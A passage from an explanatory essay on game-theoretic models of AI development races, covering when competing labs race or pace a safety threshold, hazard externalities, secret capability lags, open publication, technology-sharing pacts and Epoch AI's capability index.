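People don't behave quite as the models predict. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had volunteers play a race based on another of Harris and Vickers's models, in which the first player to win ten rounds takes the prize. Tied players invested more as they neared the end. But leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap grew. Hammond notes that Zizzo's players had limited budgets and paid for effort under a somewhat different rule, so the experiment isn't a clean test. Still, the idea that a close race makes everyone try hardest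 has more support from theory than from observed behaviour.

In these models, the worst that a race can do is waste money, and a laggard quits because research is expensive and second place earns nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research is free, second place earns something, and the research itself can cause a disaster.

### Capability, safety and profit

Drew Fudenberg, who also worked on the 1983 paper, and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. They ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever pace the frontier without a government making them.

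At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year of racing. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety work takes two years to raise the threshold by as much as a racing firm raises its capability in one.

Once the frontier passes the threshold, the hazard depends only on the distance between them. The hazard may jump to a positive level as soon as the frontier crosses, and it may also rise with distance, though never at an increasing rate. A pause above the threshold therefore doesn't end the hazard at once. Existing systems remain too capable for current safety knowledge, and the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

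A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits proportional to

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, each firm's profits rise by α − β for every unit the two advance together. The only harm from a disaster that the firms count is the loss of these profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any other harm.

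### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year with no risk of disaster. With a discount rate of *r*, the rate at which firms mark down future profits, each firm's future is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

times its current annual profit.

If they race together, profits grow faster, at α − β a year, but the firms face the hazard. When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, it works like an addition to the discount rate, since every future profit is a little less likely to arrive. Racing is then worth

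1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here λ is the yearly risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the yearly growth they give up.

In an invented example, α − β is 10 percent a year, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 15 percent. Pacing together is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit, and the cutoff is a hazard of 5 percent a year. The firms would rather race at a hazard of 3 percent, when racing is worth 12.5 times current annual profit, and would rather pace at 8 percent, when racing is worth only 7.7 times.

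These values measure only the payoffs to the firms. At a 3 percent annual hazard, ten years of racing carries a 26 percent chance of disaster, and that chance approaches certainty if the race never ends. Anyone who would suffer from the disaster without sharing the profits has no reason to accept the firms' cutoff of 5 percent.

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. If, in the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points for each year of racing, the effective hazard is about 9.6 percent. But if the firms discount the future at 50 percent a year, it is only about 4.2 percent, because they care little about the dangerous later years. So patient firms can prefer pacing while impatient firms with the same technology prefer racing.

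### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

The comparison so far treats the two firms as if they decided together. To find out what each would do on its own, Fudenberg and Koh study two sets of instructions. In the *racing profile*, both firms always develop at full speed. The *pacing profile* is more complicated because it has to cover every position the firms might be in:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
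- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best given that its rival is racing to catch up. It may race for a while, but then it may stop and wait.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

The pacing profile is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same cutoff as in the comparison of joint values. The cutoffs match because a firm at the threshold can always race. Its rival can't go any faster, so the racing firm sets the frontier and earns at least what it would earn if both raced. If racing together is worth more than pacing together, either firm would therefore break away, even if the other promised to keep pacing.

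The racing profile remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If a leader at the threshold slows to the pace of safety while its rival races regardless, the leader loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)α a year, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. When both firms slow to that pace, each recovers (1 − *g*)β of that loss because its rival has slowed down. This amount is the gap between the two cutoffs.

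The upper cutoff depends on the separate values of α and β, whereas the joint comparison depended only on their difference. Suppose α is 20 percent and β is 10 percent.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Equilibrium | Not available; firms can't pace forever from the threshold |
| 5% to 10% a year | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
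| Above 10% a year | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

At a hazard of 8 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, with payoffs of 10 instead of 7.7, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Racing earns only 1.5 percent more, but a profit-maximising firm would still race.

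Stronger rivalry makes the trap larger. If α is 40 percent and β is 30 percent, the difference between them is still 10 percent and the joint values don't change, but racing is now an equilibrium at any hazard up to 20 percent a year.

In the model, safety work that lowers the hazard of racing can leave firms facing more risk. Cutting the hazard from 12 percent to 8 percent makes racing safer, but it also makes a lasting race possible where it was not before. If the firms then race, they face an 8 percent hazard every year instead of none. Making the threshold rise faster works better. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 4 percent, because firms that follow a fast-rising threshold give up little growth. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms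 can.

### Why a leader may wait for its rival

Under the pacing profile, a leader may stand still and let its rival catch up, because the rival will then pace too. The leader gives up a temporary advantage in exchange for growth without risk.

Suppose the hazard is 8 percent, α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent, and the leader is at the threshold, one unit ahead of its rival, a lead equal to one year's progress when racing. If the leader waits, moving only as fast as the threshold, its rival closes the gap in two years. Waiting is then worth about 9.1 times the leader's current annual profit, compared with 7.7 times for racing. A larger gap means a longer wait, which costs more profit, and beyond a gap of about 3.9 units the leader prefers to race forever.

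A large gap therefore makes the leader less willing to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for a race with a finish line, where a leader that is far ahead takes more precautions because it can still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader cannot win once and for all, and slowing down brings it lasting safety only if its rival also reaches the threshold and slows down. The two results no longer conflict when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because a leader at the threshold then waits however far behind its rival is.

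The follower has good reasons to hurry. Its progress adds no danger as long as it stays below the frontier, and moving slowly would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

Pacing may also come too late. Suppose the firms are level but already above the threshold, with the same 8 percent hazard. They would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years, and a pause of that length carries about a 17 percent chance of disaster. If catching up would take longer, waiting would sacrifice too much growth and involve too much danger, so both firms race forever even though they are following the pacing profile. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a leader that intends to wait may also race further above the threshold before stopping. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff.

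### Threats, turns and a limit on the danger

The strategies above depend only on where the firms and the threshold are now, but firms can also respond to what happened earlier. For example, both might pace until one breaks away, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. The threat works exactly when each firm prefers pacing together to racing together at every level they will reach. In the example, this requires a hazard of at least 5 percent, so threats don't change the lower cutoff.

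Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe. When α is greater than the discount rate and the hazard combined, the firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races above the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. Both firms profit, but the racing exposes everyone to the hazard.

At the other extreme, racing can be the only possible outcome, whatever the firms threaten or promise. This happens only if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily. With α at 20 percent and β at 10 percent, the discount rate and the effective hazard would have to total more than 50 percent a year. The total in the example's 3 percent case is far below that, so although steady pacing is ruled out there, perpetual racing may not be the only alternative.

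Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound applies when firms start tied at the threshold, safety advances at more than half of racing speed, and the discount rate is above α. The derivation begins with a firm that pauses. Because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has reason to avoid one, the pausing firm can count on earning some minimum amount. The rival can count on a similar minimum later, which makes the firm's own minimum higher than it first appeared. Repeating this argument raises the minimum until it settles.

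The firms' speed limit caps their total profits, and accumulated hazard reduces the profits they can expect to collect. A path so dangerous that their average expected profits fall below the guaranteed minimum can't be an equilibrium. There is therefore a limit on how much hazard can accumulate by any given date, and so on the probability of disaster by then.

This result covers every equilibrium in the model, including those with elaborate threats. It offers limited reassurance, because the minimum may be no higher than what a firm gets from nonstop racing. The bound then equals the probability of disaster from nonstop racing. This is always the case when racing is worth more than pacing.

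### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond to a rival's progress only if that progress is visible. AI companies keep models in-house before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of *L* years between developing a capability and deploying it. A model affects profits and the hazard only once it is deployed, which is also when the rival learns about it.

A firm that secretly starts racing gets *L* years before its rival reacts. By then it has built up a gap of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both firms race from that point on. With an 8 percent hazard and the earlier values of α and β, breaking away in secret is worth

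12.5 − 4.8 × e^(−0.08*L*)

times annual profit, once the profits already fixed by the lag are left out. When there is no lag, this is 7.7, the value of racing together. It rises as the lag grows, and when it passes 10 the firms can no longer sustain pacing. Applying the same calculation to other hazards gives the following limits.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
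|---|---|
| 5.2% a year | About 5 months |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 8% a year | 8.2 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

More intense rivalry also lowers the limit. If α is 40 percent and β is 30 percent, the limit at an 8 percent hazard drops from 8.2 years to about 2. A lag of a few months would therefore break up pacing mainly when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing, or when rivalry is very intense.

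Greater openness lets pacing hold under a wider range of conditions. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. But openness doesn't make firms choose pacing. In the version with a lag, racing together is an equilibrium whatever the lag or hazard, because a firm that slows down alone from a tie can't lower the frontier its rival is setting. This is consistent with the upper cutoff because Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium in this version, which doesn't check what firms would do after every possible history.

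Quick information about rivals also weakens competition in the 1983 patent race, but for a different reason. There, it lets the leader respond before the follower can jump ahead, so the follower quits, leaving a monopoly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets a firm punish a rival that breaks away, so both can hold back and stay in business.

Disclosure can also help a rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier two-stage model in which one firm's success always benefits its opponent, because it shows that the problem is easier than the opponent might have feared. When firms can hide a success, as the 2016 paper assumes, the opponent benefits in this way only if the success comes soon after the competition begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn nothing useful from each other's progress, so their case for openness leaves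 out this drawback. *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which studies races where firms keep their progress secret, finds that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous is also doubtful. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If undeployed models also add to the hazard, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns anything from the new capability, which makes secret racing less attractive. But a disaster could then come from a model that no rival or regulator knows exists.

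### Two firms, one threshold, one frontier

With more than two firms, any single firm at the threshold can end the pacing by racing, and a leader may have to wait for several followers rather than one. Disagreement about the danger would also matter more. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, but suppose one firm believes it is 3 percent while the others believe it is 8 percent. The optimistic firm values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 10, so it races and the frontier rises for everyone, which means the least worried firm effectively decides for the whole industry.

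A model with two permanent firms also leaves out new entrants. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The model can't be used to test that warning, or to predict whether a newcomer would respect a pace that the established firms had agreed on.

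The safety threshold is more troubling, because the cutoffs depend heavily on it. In the model, firms can't affect how fast it moves, but in practice companies do much safety research themselves. If a firm could pay to raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, joint pacing would be worth 11.1 instead of 10 to both firms, but the firm that paid would get only its own share of the benefit. Each would probably spend too little and hope that the other spent more. A pause might also speed up safety research if engineers moved from building models to testing them, or slow it down if researchers needed more advanced models to study the problems those models cause.

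The firms also know exactly where the threshold is, which nobody does in reality. When the hazard jumps at the threshold, a small mistake can lead to a large loss. In the example with an 8 percent hazard, firms that pace just above the true threshold face that hazard every year and still give up the growth from racing. Their future is worth 5.6 times current profit, compared with 7.7 times if they race. A cautious firm would stay some distance below its best estimate of the threshold. If the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, a small mistake leads to only a small loss.

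A follower can catch up harmlessly only because the hazard is assumed to depend on the frontier alone. Suppose instead that each firm above the threshold adds 4 percentage points, for a total of 8 when both are above it. A firm that slows down alone then removes only its own 4 points. By the reasoning behind the upper cutoff, racing would stop being an equilibrium only when each firm's own contribution exceeded 10 percent, or 20 percent in total. Adding up the dangers therefore makes the race harder to escape by acting alone. In the models with a finish line, by contrast, adding them up gave each side a better reason to stay out, because staying out meant one fewer system in the world.

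Danger might also come from speed, as in Gan's model. If the danger lies in each step into new territory, it ends when the firms stop advancing. A 2.3-year wait above the threshold would then carry no chance of disaster, instead of a 17 percent chance.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume whenever they like. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping irreversible and concentrates on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped and on what it believes about its rival's rationality. Companies that can restart training within weeks are closer to the firms in the first model. A company whose staff and investors would leave during a long pause might not be able to restart, so it would need much more confidence in its rival before it stopped.

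## What changes when developers share one frontier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are on the same capability scale, but each has to advance through its own work, which is enough to keep them racing. Gan solves his model twice, once with a separate frontier for each lab and once with a single frontier that all labs advance together. The technology, danger and prize are the same in both versions, so the difference in results comes only from sharing the frontier.

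### Speed, safety knowledge and danger

Each lab in Gan's model divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The safety share is fixed, so a lab chooses only how much goes to capability research. It makes that choice once for the whole race, which Gan calls the takeoff period.

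At full speed this period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. A lab therefore needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second. Halving the share of compute used for research to 25 percent postpones the finish only from 18 months to 22.1, because the pace depends on the square root of research compute and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level.

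The model includes two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from using an AI system of a given capability, and it accumulates month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

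When labs are at full speed, the safety knowledge gained from an extra month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percent, while the extra month of exposure raises it by about 2.6 percent. Gan calls the net reduction, about 8.3 percent when calculated from unrounded figures, the value of a month, or *V*. If every lab took one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. In his baseline, *V* is larger when labs are moving faster.

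### The hurdle for a month of delay

How large does *V* have to be before a lab accepts another month? Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every lab and aims to maximise their joint payoff. A month's delay costs the labs *r*, the monthly discount rate, because their profits arrive later. No lab falls behind another. Delay is worthwhile when

*V* ≥ *r*.

Now suppose *N* labs choose separately, but a lottery decides who gets the prize, so speed doesn't help anyone win it. If one lab waits a month, only its own frontier becomes safer. In the baseline that frontier carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the lab's delay lowers the total by *V*/*N* and still costs the lab *r*. It waits only if *V*/*N* ≥ *r*, or

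*V* ≥ *Nr*.

With three labs, two-thirds of the benefit of one lab's caution goes to its rivals. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Finally, suppose speed does affect the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to timing. From a tie, waiting a month lowers a lab's chance of winning by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². If π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, this costs the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its own stake. It waits if *V*/*N* is at least *r* plus that cost. Multiplying by *N* gives

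*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan's baseline has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Suppose each lab is worth $100 billion whether or not it wins, and the winner gets another $300 billion. Each lab's expected value is then $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. If one lab waits a month while the others don't, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Discounting raises the cost to 2.75 percent. Since the lab counts only a third of the hazard it removes, *V* has to be three times this cost, or about 8.3 percent.

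The labs slow down until *V* has fallen to the hurdle, and the table shows where they stop. In the third row, the labs still compete, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds. The length of takeoff in that row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
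| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate labs, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate labs, contest for the prize, each counting all its own hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs, contest for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

A lab can't do much about this alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. A lone firm has even less effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the rival sets the frontier and the danger stays the same.

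A promise by all three labs to keep to the slow pace wouldn't last either, because near that pace, a lab that arrived a month before the others would gain 2.75 percent of its stake, while its share of the added hazard would be less than 0.1 percent. An agreement that covers safety audits but not speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't change the hurdle.

### How much of the race is due to the prize?

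The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest while labs still choose separately lowers it to 12 percent, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the difference.

But one can also remove the externality first. Making each lab count all the hazard it creates lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent, and then removing the contest lowers it from 33 to 6 percent. In this order, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Its average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

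The order matters because the externality magnifies the effect of the prize. The contest adds 2.5 points to the hurdle of a lab that counts all its own hazard, and 7.5 points to that of a lab that counts only a third of it. The share of the race due to the prize therefore depends on what else is held fixed.

The answer also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. When Gan assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers that probability to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality is the larger cause on average.

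The race is worse when small leads count for more. If κ is half as large, the labs take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If κ is twice as large, they put the maximum 95 percent of their compute into research and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 percent probability of catastrophe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, similarly conclude that when states compete over a dangerous military technology, the race is usually more dangerous if a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

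### What the calibration assumes

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also took from it a 40 percent probability of catastrophe if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. All three numbers are the group's judgments. He then assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and he set κ to the value that produces this split. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works from the same scenario and describes its numbers as based on judgments about risk rather than estimated probabilities.

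So the model assumes that competition produces an 18-month takeoff and calculates how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule. The prize's large role in the hurdle is also mostly assumed. Discounting and the externality supply 0.75 of the required 8.3 points, and Gan assigns the rest to the contest. If labs hurry for some other reason, perhaps because their leaders think the danger is small, his method will wrongly attribute that hurry to the prize.

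In Gan's model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the externality alone push labs past the 50 percent research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the probability in his model, but a lab whose leaders put the risk in that range would have little reason to slow down even if a lottery decided the prize.

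The main comparison holds under some changes. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 4 percent. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50 percent research, because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months and labs have more reason to get through them quickly. With κ at its baseline value, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum.

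The 6 percent figure needs more caution than the direction of the result. Spending 0.06 percent of compute on capability research is close to stopping it. This is the best choice in the model partly because the labs earn nothing from customers until the takeoff is over, and partly because losing 0.25 percent a month is small next to the risk of losing everything. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes customers' gains from better models and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

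### If every lab publishes at once

If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier. A lab then can't improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up, so the contest term drops out of the hurdle.

The externality disappears as well. When one of three labs does more research, it moves the shared frontier by only a third as much as if all three had done so. It therefore adds a third as much hazard and brings the finish forward by a third as much. Its condition for holding back is *V*/*N* ≥ *r*/*N*, which simplifies to *V* ≥ *r*, the same condition as under a common rule. Labs that care only about their own payoffs therefore choose the coordinated pace without anyone imposing it.

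Sharing slows the frontier in the model because labs do less research. Extra research no longer gives a lab an advantage, and it now brings forward a danger they fully share. If labs kept working as hard as before, sharing would speed up progress, as open publication usually does in science. Gan also assumes that research has no downside for a lab apart from its effects on timing and hazard. In practice the same chips could serve paying customers, so each lab would probably prefer to let the others do the research. That would slow the frontier further, possibly below the pace that is best for the labs together.

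Gan's labs publish the methods that make their systems capable, which goes well beyond the openness that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. A rival that can see a breakthrough but not copy it is still behind, so the contest goes on.

### Lags, secrets and foreign rivals

Gan presents the result as a benchmark and names three ways in which real publication falls short of it.

If a lab publishes its findings late, it has a head start until then. If a three-month delay gave it a three-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would be about 39 percent instead of 33. The advantage is modest, but every lab would seek it. The delay also brings back part of the externality, because the lab is again moving its own frontier ahead of the others.

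Private research is harder to deal with. A lab could publish most of its findings and keep the best ones, while using everything its rivals publish. Its private work would improve as its rivals shared more. Publication would therefore need enforcement for the same reason that a common speed limit would, and inspectors would have the difficult job of proving that a lab was withholding a finding. Monitoring how much compute goes to safety research wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't make the findings public.

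Gan's result covers only the labs that share, but foreign labs can read published findings too. His companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a foreign follower that starts six months behind and develops at full speed. The follower's own research grows with its compute and capability, and spillover from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month.

If American labs slowed to the 69-month pace while a follower six months behind kept to the pace of an 18-month takeoff, the follower would finish in about two years even if it learned nothing from them. Publication would help it finish sooner. The American labs would no longer be racing each other, but they would lose to the follower and still be exposed to any catastrophe it caused. The argument for publication applies to labs in different countries, but only if all of them publish.

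A lead measured in calendar time can be a poor guide to how long a pause is safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the leader could pause and still stay ahead. These can differ because the follower's research may speed up as its compute grows, and because the follower can learn from what the leader has already done.

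### Does another lab add danger?

With separate frontiers, the effect of adding labs depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's baseline, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each lab carries a third of it when there are three labs and a quarter when there are four. Adding a lab therefore makes every lab take less of the danger it creates into account, and it also adds a rival from which a faster lab can take the prize.

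Alternatively, each lab could add a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the baseline total. Each lab then takes into account the same share of its own hazard, however many labs compete. The table applies Gan's formulas to both cases, with a prize worth three times what a lab keeps if it doesn't win.

| Number of labs | Hurdle if the labs divide a fixed total hazard | Hurdle if each lab adds its own hazard |
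|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

When the total is fixed, adding labs always makes the race harder. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in the maximum of 95 percent. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, but their model splits a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute.

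When each lab adds its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, because the same prize is a smaller part of what a larger field has at stake. Labs can therefore become more careful as the field grows. The danger still increases in all of Gan's calculations, which run from one lab to five, because there are more frontiers on which something can go wrong. A larger field is thus worse whether labs share a frontier or have separate ones, but for different reasons. A rule that only limited speed would work better when they share one.

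Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*, as in their other paper, that only the most advanced system adds danger. Under that assumption, a new developer that trails the leader could raise the danger only by making the leader hurry.

Gan's two kinds of hazard suggest that each assumption may be right about part of the danger. If labs use similar methods, the first lab to train a model at a new level faces most of the step hazard, and later labs repeat a step whose outcome is partly known. State hazard grows with every additional model in use, even one no more capable than the rest, because each is another opportunity for something to go wrong. Adding a lab a few months behind the leader would then mainly add state hazard.

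If all labs publish at once, the number of labs drops out of the hurdle. It is *r* for two labs or for ten.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader that publishes everything gives up its whole advantage, but it might instead share some of its technology in return for a promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Most of those countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

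Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, a pact to share technology can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that winning is worth 100 more than losing to each side. The shared technology is worth 30 to the laggard, which no longer has to discover it, and sharing it leaves the leader 10 worse off.

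If the laggard has a 5 percent chance of winning an open race, the leader would have to give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so it doesn't offer a deal. If the laggard's chance is 40 percent, the laggard would have to give up an expected 40 to get 30, so it prefers to race. With these numbers, both sides gain from a deal when the laggard's chance is between 10 and 30 percent.

If the rewards were low, a laggard far behind might drop out without being offered anything, as the follower did in the 1983 patent race. The example also leaves out accidents. If the laggard's research could cause a disaster that harmed both sides, the leader would have a reason to share even with a laggard with almost no chance of winning.

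Paying the laggard money works less well than sharing technology, because nobody can enforce the promise. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it pulls further ahead while the laggard stands still, and after a few years it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will refuse. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, and this threat keeps the leader in the pact. Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

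Unlike Gan's open publication, the bargain frees the leader from hurrying to stay ahead in the dangerous line of work once the laggard has left it. The leader also keeps its lead, which makes the bargain easier for a government to accept than giving everything away.

The difficulty is finding something to share, because the pact depends on the two sides being able to separate the dangerous technology from the useful one. Even nuclear technology can't be separated cleanly, since enrichment plants can serve reactors or bombs. Separation would be harder with AI if Pachocki is right that most abilities come from one training process. A leader that shared better training methods to help its rival build a medical system would also help it build everything else. Safety research may be the easiest thing to give away, and *Agreements Have a Clock* considers an agreement that commits the follower to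 the leader's safety research. But the follower might not consider that enough compensation for leaving the race.

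## How alike the leading systems are

The two pictures rest on different factual assumptions about how much one developer's system differs from another's. Systems can be alike in some ways and not others. Two systems may be about equally capable but get different questions wrong, or they may make the same mistakes but differ in alignment, so that one stays within its instructions and the other doesn't. The single-scale picture requires systems at the same level to be about equally dangerous, and similar test scores are only indirect evidence that they are.

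### One number for capability

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Few benchmarks stay useful for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Their replacements are too hard for older models, so models from different years have few useful tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

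The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers helped to write. It resembles a way of comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model at 140 should score 39 percent and a model at 150 should score 59 percent. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper slope, the same models should score 25 and 72 percent.

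Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using information about who built a model, when they released it or how much computing power they used. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

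The formula gives each model a single capability number, so it would put models on one line even if a single number described them poorly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checks for this with a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on.

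The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so models that rank high on it tend to do well at everything from science questions to programming. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the others looked like noise. Epoch also found that a model's ECI predicts its scores on individual benchmarks very well. Most models have no scores on most tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

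The second component is small, but it is the clearest pattern left after accounting for general capability, and it reflects a difference between two developers. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job on a computer over many steps, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

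Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general scores with their scores on versions of the index restricted to one field. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude has done better in software engineering than its general score would suggest. Its weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. By the rule of thumb from the launch, one point corresponds to about 15 percent in task length. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each field's scale rises at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores can show a company's relative strengths but not which field is advancing fastest.

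### Does a common scale mean similar systems?

Different benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

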